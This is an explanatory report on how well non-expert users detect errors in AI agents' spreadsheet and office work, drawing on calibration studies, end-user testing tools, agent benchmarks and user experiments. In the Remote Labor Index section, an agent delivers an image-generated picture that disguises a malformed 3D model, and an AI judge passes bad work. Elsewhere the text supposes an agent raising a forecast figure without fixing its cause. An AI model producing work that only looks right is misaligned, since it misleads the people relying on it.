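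Reithel, Nichols and Robinson (1996) showed people a short and a long spreadsheet with poor formatting, and a short and a long one with good formatting. People were much more confident in the long, well-formatted spreadsheet than in the other three, although a longer spreadsheet is more likely to contain an error. The participants were judging spreadsheets that someone else had built, so it is hard to explain their confidence by errors they had fixed. Panko's 2003 paper suggests that they saw a spreadsheet too big to check easily, took the formatting as a sign of quality and stopped thinking about it. His later paper suggests that people faced with a hard question answer an easier one instead. Either way, the manager is in the same position as these participants when she opens a long, tidy workbook from an agent.

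Research on experts gives some support to the idea that people need to learn about their misses. Expert bridge players, who see how each hand turns out and analyse it, are well calibrated. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands but have no need to analyse them, and they are no better calibrated about blackjack than anyone else. This comparison does not rule out the rival explanations, because bridge players, unlike dealers, also lose when they are wrong. Panko's experiments cannot distinguish between the explanations either, because he did not vary how tedious checking was or the consequences of an error. All of the explanations may be partly right.

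### How well people judge their own work with AI

Someone who uses AI to answer a question has to decide whether to accept the answer, which is a small version of the manager's decision. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave 246 people 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT, which was running the older model GPT-4o, at least once per question. In a follow-up with 452 people, about half used ChatGPT and the rest worked alone. Both groups could earn a 50 pence bonus for estimating their own scores accurately.

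Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, repeated the exercise with newer models, 559 people and ten questions. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, some also saw a summary of its reasoning, and some saw the full reasoning first and could then reveal the answer. The table shows how many questions people thought they had got right and how many they actually got right.

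| Experiment and group | Questions | Believed right | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, ChatGPT, no bonus | 20 | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| 2024, ChatGPT, bonus | 20 | 17.1 | 13.3 |
| 2024, no AI, bonus | 20 | 13.6 | 9.7 |
| 2026, answer only | 10 | 7.9 | 6.2 |
| 2026, answer and summary | 10 | 8.1 | 6.1 |
| 2026, full reasoning | 10 | 7.9 | 5.5 |

Every group overestimated its score. The 50 pence bonus for an accurate estimate made no visible difference, which is weak evidence against the idea that people misjudge their work because mistakes have no consequences for them. But the bonus was small and did not reward correct answers.

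People who worked without AI overestimated their scores by 3.9 questions, and ChatGPT users overestimated theirs by 3.8. Using ChatGPT raised scores by 3.6 questions and people's estimates of their scores by 3.5, so overconfidence barely changed. The first 2024 study had suggested that AI made overconfidence worse, because its participants were about twice as biased as people who had answered the same questions without AI in an earlier study by other researchers. That difference did not reappear when Fernandes and colleagues recruited their own comparison group.

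The overestimates in the 2026 experiment also need careful interpretation. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was right only half the time, so anyone who trusted it would do badly. People who saw the full reasoning overestimated most, but they also used a different, smaller model, so the reasoning may not be the cause.

Participants rated their confidence after every question, so researchers could also test whether people knew which of their answers were wrong. The measure is how often a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence ratings would give 50%. In the 2024 follow-up the figure was 62% with ChatGPT and 61% without, and in 2026 it was between 56% and 59%. People who rechecked the answers they felt least sure of would therefore find slightly more errors than people who rechecked the same number at random.

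The 2026 experiment also used the Brier score, which combines both kinds of accuracy. It is the average squared difference between a person's confidence, from 0 to 1, and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The three groups averaged between 0.29 and 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always giving their confidence as 50%.

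One possible cause is that people let the AI do the thinking and so have little basis for judging its answer. In the first 2024 study, 59% of participants described relying heavily on ChatGPT, often by pasting in the question and accepting the reply. *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?* (Cheatle and Banks, 2026) also reports that relying on AI in this way makes people's confidence a poorer match for their accuracy. People can also misjudge how much they rely on AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people used AI on simple tasks more often than people predicted, and found no evidence that it saved them time or effort.

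Other experiments have had different results. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test. On average, those who had worked without AI underestimated their scores by 0.9 questions and those in the four AI groups by 0.5 to 0.7, a difference that was not statistically significant. Overconfidence is not universal, then, and may depend on the task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI help were still overconfident, but better calibrated than those without it. AI can improve calibration simply by raising people's accuracy more than their confidence.

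All of these tasks are smaller than the manager's. People could answer about half of the law-school questions unaided, but she could not have built any of the forecast. Her situation is closer to the coding-agent experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which confident people missed silent defects.

### Does knowing about AI help?

Training people to understand AI may not make them less overconfident. In both of the 2024 studies, the higher ChatGPT users rated their technical understanding of AI, the more they overestimated their scores. In Aalto University's announcement of the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, co-author Robin Welsch says that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence".

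The data do not support a claim that strong. The correlation was about 0.2 in each study, so technical understanding accounted for around 4% of the variation in how far people overestimated. How critically people assess AI and how well they can apply it, which the questionnaire also covered, were even more weakly related to overestimation. The researchers also did not teach anyone about AI, so they could not show that knowledge causes overconfidence.

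Another problem is that the questionnaire asked people to rate their own knowledge, and people who overrate their knowledge may well overrate their test scores too. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' ratings of their own AI skills predicted neither how they used AI during a science task nor how well they did on it. The correlation could therefore come entirely from people who wrongly think they understand AI. To find out whether real knowledge helps, researchers would need to test what people know before asking them to estimate their scores.

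## How people without programming training test software

The marketing manager could test her workbook without reading its formulas, by typing in some inputs and checking whether the resulting figures are right. Testing seems to suit her better than reading them would, because she only has to recognise a right answer. Long before AI agents existed, researchers built tools to help untrained people test their own spreadsheets, and studied how well those people could tell right answers from wrong ones.

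### Programming for one's own use

End-user programmers write formulas or code to get their own work done. *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering* (Ko, Abraham and colleagues, 2011) gives examples such as teachers who calculate grades in a spreadsheet and scientists who write simulations. It cites a projection that by 2012 over 55 million Americans would use spreadsheets and databases at work, while under 3 million would be professional programmers. The paper defines end-user programming by its purpose, so a professional who writes a quick script for herself also counts, but most end-user programmers have little programming experience.

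Professional teams usually write down what a program should do before they build it. End-user programmers rarely do, because they are working for themselves and often discover what they want only as they go. A teacher may not decide how to grade a missed test until a pupil misses one. With nothing written down, she can only compare the program's output with her own sense of what is right. Similarly, the manager may not realise that she wanted an agent to treat holidays separately until she sees a forecast that ignores them.

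End-user programmers also rarely test systematically, since the program is only a means to an end. Professional developers spend more time testing and maintaining code than writing it. The scientists in one study that Ko and colleagues cite thought testing unimportant compared with the risks in the science itself. That may be sensible for a calculation that someone will use once, but people often keep using code they meant to throw away, and colleagues copy it. When end-user programmers do notice a fault, they tend to change the code until it appears to work, which often adds new errors.

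### The oracle problem

A test is useful only if the tester has a way to determine whether the output is right, which computer scientists call an oracle. A computer can detect a crash without help, but it can't determine that a month of apples should cost $160 and not $1,352. *TerzoN Human in the Loop Software Testing with a Composite Oracle* (2025) notes that this problem still has no general solution. Some tools write tests automatically by recording what a program does now, but these tests treat the program's existing mistakes as correct. Most end-user programmers have to rely on their own judgement.

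End-user programmers often misjudge whether a value is correct. Ko and colleagues report that in studies from 2005, including one by Phalgune and colleagues on these mistakes, they misjudged between 5% and 23% of the spreadsheet values they assessed. In all of the studies, people were much more likely to accept a wrong value than to reject a right one.

These percentages may overstate how well people find errors, because they are shares of all judgements and most values in a spreadsheet are usually right. If 10 values out of 100 are wrong and someone approves all 100, only 10% of her judgements are mistaken, but she has found none of the errors.

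Someone can correctly judge that a value is right and still miss a faulty formula. A formula that adds two cells when it should multiply them gives the right answer if both cells contain 2. Spreadsheets also encourage people to trust a formula too soon by showing its result immediately. Ko and colleagues report that people become significantly more overconfident when they get immediate results with no indication of whether the results are correct.

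### What You See Is What You Test

Gregg Rothermel, Margaret Burnett and colleagues designed a testing method called "What You See Is What You Test" for people who would never plan a set of tests, and built it into a research spreadsheet named Forms/3. *Integrating Automated Test Generation into the WYSIWYT Spreadsheet Testing Methodology* (Fisher, Rothermel and colleagues, 2006) describes how it works. Every cell with a formula starts with a red border. When the user believes a value is right, she ticks a box in the corner of the cell. The software then finds the links between cells that produced the value and marks them as tested. The borders change from red through purple to blue as the user tests more of the links.

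Suppose a shop sells mugs for $5 each, or $4 each on orders of 100 or more. Its spreadsheet has three cells.

| Cell | Contents |
|---|---|
| Mugs | A number that the user types in |
| Price | 4 if Mugs is at least 100, otherwise 5 |
| Total | Mugs × Price |

The software tracks five links. Two run from Mugs to Price, one for large orders and one for small orders. One runs from Mugs to Total. The last two run from Price to Total, one for the $4 price and one for the $5 price.

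The user types in 40 mugs. Price shows $5 and Total correctly shows $200, so she ticks Total. This tests three links: the small-order link from Mugs to Price, the link from Mugs to Total, and the $5 link from Price to Total. She never ticked Price, but the software counts the link into it as tested because Price helped produce a value she approved. Price now has one of its two incoming links tested and Total has two of its three, so both borders are purple.

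She then changes the order to 150 mugs. Price shows $4, Total shows $600, and she ticks Total again. That tests the two remaining links, and both borders turn blue. If she later edits the formula in Price, the software marks the affected links as untested and the blue fades.

Rothermel and his colleagues chose to track links because many spreadsheet errors are references to the wrong cell. But a blue border does not guarantee that a formula is right. If the formula in Price used "more than 100" instead of "at least 100", both tests would still give the right totals and every border would turn blue, but a customer who ordered exactly 100 mugs would pay $500 instead of $400. The method would also miss a forgotten delivery charge, because no link to it exists. The borders also turn blue if the user ticks a wrong total, which may make her more confident in a faulty spreadsheet.

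In a later version, the user can also put a cross on a wrong value, and the software uses the ticks and crosses to suggest which formula is at fault. One mistaken tick can lead it toward the wrong formula. People's crosses were more often right than their ticks, so the researchers gave crosses more weight to keep many ticks from outweighing a few crosses. Phalgune and colleagues found that this significantly improved the software's suggestions.

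Fisher and colleagues report that, in earlier experiments, the method helped end users test more thoroughly and efficiently and detect errors. Thoroughness here means the share of links tested, which the coloured borders also show. People who follow the colours will therefore score well on it, whether or not they judge the values correctly.

People also struggled to think of inputs that would test the remaining links, so the researchers added a "Help Me Test" button that searches for such inputs. Oregon State University's *End-User Software Engineering*, a 2004 summary of the group's studies, describes a trial in which 12 people had to modify a spreadsheet. The six with the button did much better than the six without it. They tried their own values first and used the button when they ran out of ideas. The trial was small and run by the people who built the tool. The button also only helps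 find inputs, so the user still has to decide whether each output is right.

### Surprise, explain, reward

People may not use a testing tool even if it works, because learning it takes effort now, while the benefit is uncertain and comes later. *Harnessing Curiosity to Increase Correctness in End-User Programming* (Wilson, Burnett and colleagues, 2003) proposed drawing people in through curiosity instead of instructing them. The researchers wanted people to write assertions, which even professional programmers are often unwilling to do. An assertion states something that must be true of a program's result, and the computer checks whether it is.

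Their example is a payroll spreadsheet with a cell for the hours an employee worked each day. When the user presses Help Me Test, the software tries various numbers and displays their range as a guess at an assertion. For Monday it might guess "-1 to 0". The user knows that nobody works negative hours and that this employer credits at most eight hours a day. The guess is deliberately bad because a worse guess surprises the user more.

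If she is curious, she can point at the guess to read where it came from, along with a suggestion to correct it so that the cell is protected against bad values. She changes the range to "0 to 8". The cell still contains -1 from the last test, so the software immediately circles it in red. This is her first reward, and from then on Help Me Test uses only sensible hours for Monday.

Assertions help more when the software also uses them to calculate the range of values each formula can produce. If each of five weekdays can have 0 to 8 hours, the week's total must be between 0 and 40. Suppose the user has entered that range for the total, but her formula counts Tuesday twice. The software calculates a range of 0 to 48 and circles both ranges because they differ. The user has found a faulty formula without reading it, using only what she knows about working hours.

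The Oregon State group tested assertions in two experiments in 2002. In the first, people whose spreadsheets already contained assertions written by computer scientists were significantly better at fixing errors than people without them. The second tested whether the surprise strategy would lead people to enter assertions themselves, and they did. Wilson and colleagues report that these assertions helped people find errors. The software never forced anyone to respond to its guesses, and some people ignored them for several minutes. In a later experiment, Oregon State University researchers compared notices that people could deal with when they chose with notices that they had to deal with immediately, and found no reason to use the immediate kind.

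Assertions require less judgement from the user than ticks do. She needs to know only that an employee cannot have worked 45 hours, not that he worked 38. The marketing manager could similarly require that forecast sales are never negative and that the recommended price is between $800 and $1,200. But a bad forecast can satisfy both conditions, and assertions can be wrong. *Oracle Improvement* (2019) reports studies in which software developers judged whether an assertion raised false alarms, missed real faults or did neither. They were right 29% of the time, slightly worse than guessing at random among the three options. A non-expert principal may therefore find assertions written by an AI no easier to judge than the program.

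### When the user is the only oracle

For some software, the correct output is whatever one person wants. For example, if an email filter learns from its owner, only she knows which messages she considers important. Groce, Kulesza and colleagues (2014), in *You Are the Only Possible Oracle*, studied how such a person could find the most mistakes while checking the fewest outputs. They note that spreadsheet users seem willing to judge only a few test cases, perhaps fewer than ten, so the choice of cases matters a great deal.

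The researchers recruited 48 people, none of them computer science students, to test a program that sorted online messages into four topics: cars, motorcycles, computers and religion. In each ten-minute session, a participant had 200 messages, 30 of which the program had misclassified. Everyone tried four versions of the testing tool. One gave no advice, and the other three each highlighted a different kind of message: those the program had classified with low confidence, those unlike the messages it was trained on, and those with few informative words.

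Without advice, people found an average of 6.5 of the 30 mistakes (22%). They found 12.2 (41%) when the tool highlighted messages the program was unsure about, and about ten with each of the other two kinds of advice. Even with the most helpful kind, people missed more than half of the mistakes.

Most of their judgements were sound. People agreed with the message's original newsgroup 94% of the time when they firmly marked a topic as right, and 77% of the time when they firmly marked one as wrong. Crosses were less accurate than ticks, unlike in the spreadsheet studies, but they were much more informative compared with chance. The program had sorted 85% of the messages correctly, so a tick on a random message would be right 85% of the time and a cross only 15%.

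The tool also copied each judgement to similar messages, so in a typical session 55 actions by the user covered 117 messages. The copied ticks, which marked approval, were right 92% of the time, but the copied crosses, which marked objections, were right only 19% of the time.

Highlighting the messages a program classified with low confidence can draw people away from the mistakes it made with high confidence. One of the hardest mistakes to find was a short message asking about the Mission Aviation Fellowship, a Christian charity, that the program had filed under computers with high confidence. Only 9 of 24 people caught it when the tool highlighted low-confidence messages, compared with 19 of 23 when it highlighted messages with few informative words.

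Anyone can read a message and see whether it is about motorcycles, so the participants' main difficulty was finding the right messages to read. The marketing manager, by contrast, could look at a wrong sales forecast and not realise it was wrong.

### Judging AI-written work by what it shows

People who use AI to write formulas and code often judge them by the output alone. Sarkar and colleagues' 2022 review of what it is like to program with AI discusses GridBook, a research spreadsheet that let people write formulas in ordinary English. GridBook's users judged the AI's formulas by eyeballing the results. This takes little effort, but it may miss errors that don't make the results look wrong.

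*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who practise "vibe coding", which means asking an AI for software in ordinary language and judging it mainly by running it. A third had no programming training, a third were novices and a third were professionals. All three groups tended to agree that AI-written code sometimes looks correct but behaves incorrectly, and they gave similar ratings of its quality. But the untrained group was less able to do anything about the risk. They were more likely than professionals to respond to an error by asking the AI again instead of debugging the code, and more likely to give up because they could not understand the code. About 45% of professionals said they always check the code before using it, and the only people who said they never do were in the untrained group.

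The groups differed modestly in some habits, but they gave similar answers about whether they test or review code carefully, trust code they do not understand, or just run it once to see if it works. These answers are self-reported, and a professional may take "testing carefully" to mean reading the code, while someone else may take it to mean clicking a few buttons.

How people check code may depend more on practice writing it than on training. When Fawzy and colleagues accounted for how much people used AI and how much code they wrote without it, a person's group no longer predicted how they checked. People who wrote more code without AI checked AI-written code more often and were less likely to simply ask the AI again. The survey cannot show that writing code makes people better checkers, because careful people may also choose to write more code themselves. Nearly half of the untrained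 group never wrote code without AI.

Asking the AI again relies on the AI finding the cause of a fault from a description of what looks wrong. *The Observability Gap* (Wang and Wang, 2026) tested this with an agent that wrote code to build scenes in Blender, a 3D graphics program. The agent started with no ready-made functions and had to develop its own, guided by a person who commented only on the pictures it produced. A scene succeeded if every object was present, was a plausible size, rested on the ground and didn't collide with anything else. The agent developed useful functions, but none of its full scenes met all four conditions. Its faults persisted, changing from one kind to another.

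The person giving feedback could see the faults, unlike a spreadsheet user who approves a wrong value. But many different bugs can produce the same visible fault, and a comment on the picture does not identify which bug caused it. When the researchers added a small amount of knowledge about the code, the agent began to make steady progress again. Most coding agents do not have to build their functions from nothing, so the 0% success rate is weak evidence of how often they fail in ordinary use. But the manager could easily face the same difficulty. If she tells her agent that the December forecast looks too low, the agent could raise the figure without fixing the cause, which might be a missing holiday effect, a wrong date range or a misread column.

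## How often agents get spreadsheet and office work wrong

A better agent can reduce the marketing manager's risk of accepting a bad forecast as much as better checking can. Suppose she gives an agent 100 jobs and it gets 20 wrong. If she notices 17% of the faulty ones, she rejects three or four and accepts about 17 along with the 80 good ones, so about 17% of the work she accepts is wrong. If she notices 57% of the faulty ones, that share falls to 10%. Both detection rates come from experiments in which people checked an AI's work.

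More generally, if a share e of the agent's outputs is wrong and she catches a share d of the wrong ones, then the share of accepted work that is wrong is e(1 − d) / (1 − ed). The numerator is the wrong work she misses, and the denominator is everything she accepts.

| Agent's outputs that are wrong | Accepted work that is wrong if she catches 17% | Accepted work that is wrong if she catches 57% |
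|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 39% |
| 20% | 17% | 10% |
| 10% | 8% | 5% |
| 5% | 4% | 2% |

Halving the agent's error rate from 20% to 10% helps her slightly more than raising her detection rate from 17% to 57%. The formula holds only if she never rejects good work. If she caught 57% of the faulty workbooks but also rejected a fifth of the good ones, 12% of the workbooks she accepted would be wrong instead of 10%.

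### Questions about real workbooks

*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tested agents on the kind of question a colleague might ask about a workbook. Professionals in 13 fields wrote 70 requests, each with a file. Half the files have more than about 3,600 filled cells, and most requests give no hint of where to look. The agent gets up to an hour with the file and answers in text. An AI judge then compares the answer with an expert's list of criteria for that request, and the agent passes only if it meets all of them. There are 791 criteria in total, or about 11 per request.

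The researchers, at the data company Surge AI, tested 20 configurations, each a model with a particular setting for how much it reasons. The best, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38.3% of its attempts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 30.3%, and the median was 19.3%.

In one task, a property professional asked for a table of tenancies with rent discounts about to end or with "actionable breaks", which are clauses that let someone end a lease early. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 correctly listed six tenancies but left out three more that qualified only because the tenant could break the lease. Those three were on a separate sheet of break clauses, where a filter hid one of them. Someone who checked each row of the answer against the workbook would have found nothing wrong, as with many omissions in spreadsheets that people build.

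An agent can also wrongly report that information does not exist. When asked about products awaiting certification, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recommended two and said the workbook did not identify who was handling a pending certification. Another sheet contained that information and showed that only one of the products was cleared. Garre and colleagues describe only four failed attempts in detail, so their paper can't show how common this kind of error is.

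The best model's failure rate of 62% is probably higher than the rate for ordinary workbook questions, because each professional started from a kind of work in which AI models had already failed them. The grading is also strict. An agent that met each of 11 criteria 92% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all of them, and so pass, in only 40% of its attempts. Such strict grading may be fair for the list of tenancies, where a missing entry could cost money, but some criteria matter less than others.

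The scores also date from September 2026, before the release of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Newer models have tended to do better on this test. For example, Gemini 4 Argon scored 28 points higher than Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Why the scores differ so much

Other tests of office work give very different results. SpreadsheetBench tests whether an agent can carry out a specific instruction, and *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without* (Sigurðarson, 2026) reports how an agent from the spreadsheet company GRID did on it. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) covers whole business workflows, such as building a financial model or finding and fixing errors. APEX-Agents, part of Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, is a set of long tasks in banking, law and consulting. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a short request and a folder of about 20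 files, many of them irrelevant, for work that would take a professional about two days. The table gives the GRID agent's score on SpreadsheetBench and the best model's score on each of the other tests.

| Test | Work | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench, 400 verified tasks | Carrying out an instruction in a spreadsheet | 91% |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, law and consulting | 76% |
| GDP.xlsx | Answering questions about a workbook | 38% |
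| SpreadsheetBench 2 | Business workflows in spreadsheets | 35% |
| DAYJOB | Healthcare | 25% |
| DAYJOB | Finance | 24% |

Differences between the models explain little of this spread. Claude Opus 5.5 alone scored 73.5% on APEX-Agents, 30.3% on GDP.xlsx and about 24% on both parts of DAYJOB, so most of the difference must come from the tasks and the grading. An agent's error rate, like a spreadsheet's, depends heavily on what counts as an error. When Finley and colleagues accepted any attempt that met 90% of the criteria, Opus 5.5's score rose to 62% in healthcare and 58% in finance.

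The looser standard can pass work with serious mistakes because it treats all criteria as equally important. In one DAYJOB task, a fund administrator asks whether anything should stop a new client's first reports from going out that day. Someone has entered a share price given in South African cents as if it were in rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears as $26 million. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol missed this error. It advised holding the reports because of two smaller pricing problems totaling $132,000, and wrote that it had found no other reason to hold them. A person who trusted this careful-looking memo would have fixed the two smaller problems and sent the client a report that was wrong by $25.7 million.

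A correct answer can also leave out what the client most needs to know. Surge AI's *DAYJOB: Tax* (2026) describes a woman who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. An agent correctly told her that either date would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It did not mention that she would stop meeting it around the end of August 2027, which would matter a great deal if the sale fell through. She hadn't asked about a deadline and had no reason to know there was one.

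The research group Epoch AI tested models on work that its own staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research, rather than on tasks chosen for their difficulty. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found in October that the best models earned 65% of the available marks on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models, including the two in the title, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. The tasks come from one research organisation, but the result suggests that low scores in other tests are not due only to choosing hard tasks or using old models.

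### Giving AI the wall task

Researchers have also given language models the wall-building bid that Panko used to measure human error. In the version Grossman and colleagues print, a contractor wants bids for a wall 20 feet long, 6 feet high and 2 feet thick, in either lava rock or brick. Two workers each work three eight-hour days at $10 an hour, and benefits add 20% to wages. Lava rock costs $3 per cubic foot and brick costs $2, and each bid must add 30% for profit. The correct bids are $1,684.80 for lava rock and $1,372.80 for brick.

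*Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (2025) tried a British version, with granite instead of lava rock. Its table of results lists 16 models that got both bids right and four that got them wrong, although the number given in its text is five. The wrong bids were all 19% to 46% too high. Two models were £748.80 too high on both walls, which suggests that they miscalculated the labour, the main cost the two walls share. A customer who had never priced a wall could easily believe any of these figures.

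Between a fifth and a quarter of the models therefore failed. In Panko's experiments, between 24% and 52% of people made an error on the wall. The models seem to have done somewhat better, but the comparison is rough. Panko counted any error in a student's spreadsheet, whereas the 2025 test compared only the final bids. Several of the models were versions of the same product. The exercise has been in print since the 1990s, so the models' training data may have included solutions to it. The models are all old now, and current ones would probably solve the wall easily.

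Grossman and colleagues looked at the spreadsheets as well as the bids. They gave the task twice to their add-on for GPT-4o, once with instructions to use formulas and once without. Both times it first produced the right bids as plain numbers, without formulas. A customer who checked only the totals would have found no problem until she tried to price a different wall, such as an eight-foot one. Both times the tool then offered a version with formulas. The first was nearly perfect, and the researchers would have congratulated a student who handed it in. The second opened with an error message and had some wrong or missing formulas, which a user who had seen only the first would have had little reason to expect.

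### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index measures whether agents can do paid freelance work. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it has 240 real projects in 23 fields, which took professionals over 6,000 hours and earned them more than $140,000. The projects include architecture, animation, web applications and data analysis, and most are not spreadsheet work. People compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's is at least as good.

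The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, which still fell short of the professional on nearly six projects in ten.

Some failed work looks successful. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it had used an image generator instead of basing the picture on its 3D model, which was crude and malformed. The client could have discovered this only by opening the 3D file and knowing what to look for.

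An AI judge accepted bad work much more often than the human judges did. The Center for AI Safety built it to open both sets of files and decide whether a client would accept the agent's work. The Center tuned it to agree with people about older models, but it then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. So a manager who asks a second AI to check an agent's work might well be told that bad work is fine.

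### Will checking matter less as agents improve?

The score on freelance work rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, so agents may soon make few mistakes on the work that most people give them. If an agent gets 5% of workbooks wrong and a manager catches only 17% of the faulty ones, 4% of the workbooks she accepts will be faulty. If she doesn't check at all, 5% will be, which is half the share that a much better checker accepts from an agent that is wrong 20% of the time. People already tolerate worse, since auditors have found errors in most of the working spreadsheets they examined. Better agents also help people who lack the time or ability to learn how to check, whom training courses can't help.

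People may find a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in pictures of cluttered objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Automation can also make people complacent. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues found in 1993 that people monitoring an automated system in a flight simulation caught fewer of its failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied.

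This reply is weaker than it looks, because the share of accepted work that is wrong can't exceed the agent's error rate unless the manager rejects good work more readily than bad. If the error rate falls from 20% to 5%, she is better off even if she becomes complacent and stops checking.

The more serious problem is that the error rate may rise above 5%, because people hand over harder work as agents improve. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recommends the new model for difficult, complex or long tasks, including the kind that "raises your ambitions". That is one writer's advice, and it doesn't measure how quickly people's requests get harder. But the gap between 91% on single instructions and 35% on whole workflows shows how much the error rate could rise if requests do get harder. A manager who learned to trust an agent on small edits would bring the same habits to a complete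 forecast.

She may not be able to tell when she has crossed from one to the other. On the Remote Labor Index, agents were no less likely to succeed at projects that had taken people longer. They finish in minutes some coding work that would take a person hours, yet fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. Benchmarks may also make agents look more reliable than they would be in her office. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in the Remote Labor Index and similar tests are well defined and fairly self-contained. The manager's tasks may depend on facts she doesn't think to mention, such as a competitor's upcoming price cut.

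As agents improve, people could also use them for far more work. If 20% of 100 workbooks are wrong and people catch 17% of the bad ones, about 17 bad workbooks stay in use. If the error rate falls to 5% but the number of workbooks rises to 1,000, about 42 stay in use at the same detection rate.

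## Experiments in which people check an AI's work

Even a fairly reliable agent will sometimes give the marketing manager a bad forecast, and she may be the only person who looks at it before the meeting. In three recent studies, researchers had people judge an AI's work or complete a task with an agent, then recorded which flaws they missed. People often missed serious flaws, including some that took no technical knowledge to spot. Those with technical skill did better but still missed many.

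### Marketing professionals judging an AI's analysis

Virk and Liu studied the people most like the manager. They first recruited ten people in Britain and the United States who worked in marketing, sales or business development. All ten had a degree and used marketing data at work at least once a month, and none had worked in programming or data science.

An older Meta model, Llama 3.1 70B, carried out eight tasks on a television company's sales data, such as choosing a model to predict sales. Participants never saw its code, only an explanation in plain English, which the researchers had checked against the code and corrected where necessary. Participants restated the AI's method in their own words and listed anything wrong or missing. They had good reason to check carefully, because every task came with a warning about mistakes and the best three participants earned a bonus.

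The group did not find any flaw consistently. Many of the flaws they found were each reported by only one person, and all ten people missed some that could have led to a bad decision.

A lack of technical knowledge explains only part of this. About 72% of the flaws that participants found involved data science, a third involved marketing, and 41% required neither kind of knowledge (some flaws fell into more than one group). People without technical training can criticise technical work, but not reliably. A chief marketing officer complained that "we're just supposed to trust the results" of an analysis that compared two forecasting models and reported only a mean squared error. The criticism was fair, but a marketing associate saw no obvious deficiencies in the same analysis. Other criticisms were mistaken. For example, a real-estate manager wanted the AI to test its model on more data than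 it had used to train it, which would usually make the model worse.

Participants also missed flaws that anyone might have spotted. Only five of the ten noticed that the AI had tested a single price when it was supposed to find the best one in a range. In another task, the AI looked for the mix of prices, promotions and advertising that would maximise sales, and nobody objected that it never considered spending more on advertising than the company had spent before. Virk and Liu say that people needed only critical thinking to see this problem. But the AI's choice is defensible, because the request asked for "reasonable ranges" and 27 weeks of data are a poor guide to spending levels the company has never tried. Some of the misses may therefore reflect disagreement about what counts as a flaw.

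The researchers suspected that people overlook an AI's decisions when they are hidden in a paragraph, or accept them because they can't think of an alternative. To test both ideas, they had 18 new people each read four analyses broken into clearly separated steps and four that also listed two alternatives to the AI's decisions. For example, one alternative to the mean squared error was the average size of the errors, which is easier to compare with a week's sales.

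Clear steps seemed to help people notice the simplest flaw, that the AI had tested only one price. Eight of the nine people who saw only the steps noticed it, compared with five of the ten in the first survey. With groups this small, a gap that wide would arise by chance about one time in seven. The two groups also read different analyses, because the AI had written new ones for the second survey. Of the nine people who saw alternatives as well as the steps, only four noticed the flaw. For other flaws, clear steps made no substantial difference.

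Listing alternatives to the AI's choices had mixed effects. On four of the eight tasks, people who saw alternatives found by far the most flaws, though these flaws were not directly related to the alternatives. On three other tasks, they found fewer flaws than people who saw only the steps. The lists may have made some people think harder and overwhelmed others. Two participants complained that the lists were too technical. Some people recognised when an alternative was better than the AI's choice and others did not, regardless of their professional experience or how long they spent.

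All of these participants worked from a written explanation. The manager could also question her agent or try different inputs in the workbook, but she would have less reason to check carefully than they did.

### Experts and novices using the same agent

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 employees of a large technology company produce an analysis with an agent. There were five each of data scientists, software engineers, product managers and designers. The researchers classed eight participants as experts and twelve as novices, based on how they described their own data-science experience. The experts were the five data scientists, two product managers and one software engineer.

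Participants had 30 minutes for an exercise that the company had used to hire data scientists. Applicants for those jobs had several days to complete it. Participants had to build a prototype that uses data on things like meetings and email to predict which employees will leave. Everyone used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The data did not record who had left. Participants were told this and asked to invent a stand-in for the missing record.

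When the researchers gave the agent the whole task at once, it made a mistake called label leakage. A label is the answer that a model learns to predict, which here is whether an employee left. Leakage happens when the model's inputs give away the answer. Suppose an agent marks everyone who works more than ten hours a week outside office hours as having left. It then trains a model to predict that mark, with those hours as one of the inputs. The table shows four invented employees.

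| Employee | Hours outside office hours | Invented label | Model's prediction | What really happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 14 | Left | Left | Stayed |
| Ben | 3 | Stayed | Stayed | Left |
| Chloe | 12 | Left | Left | Left |
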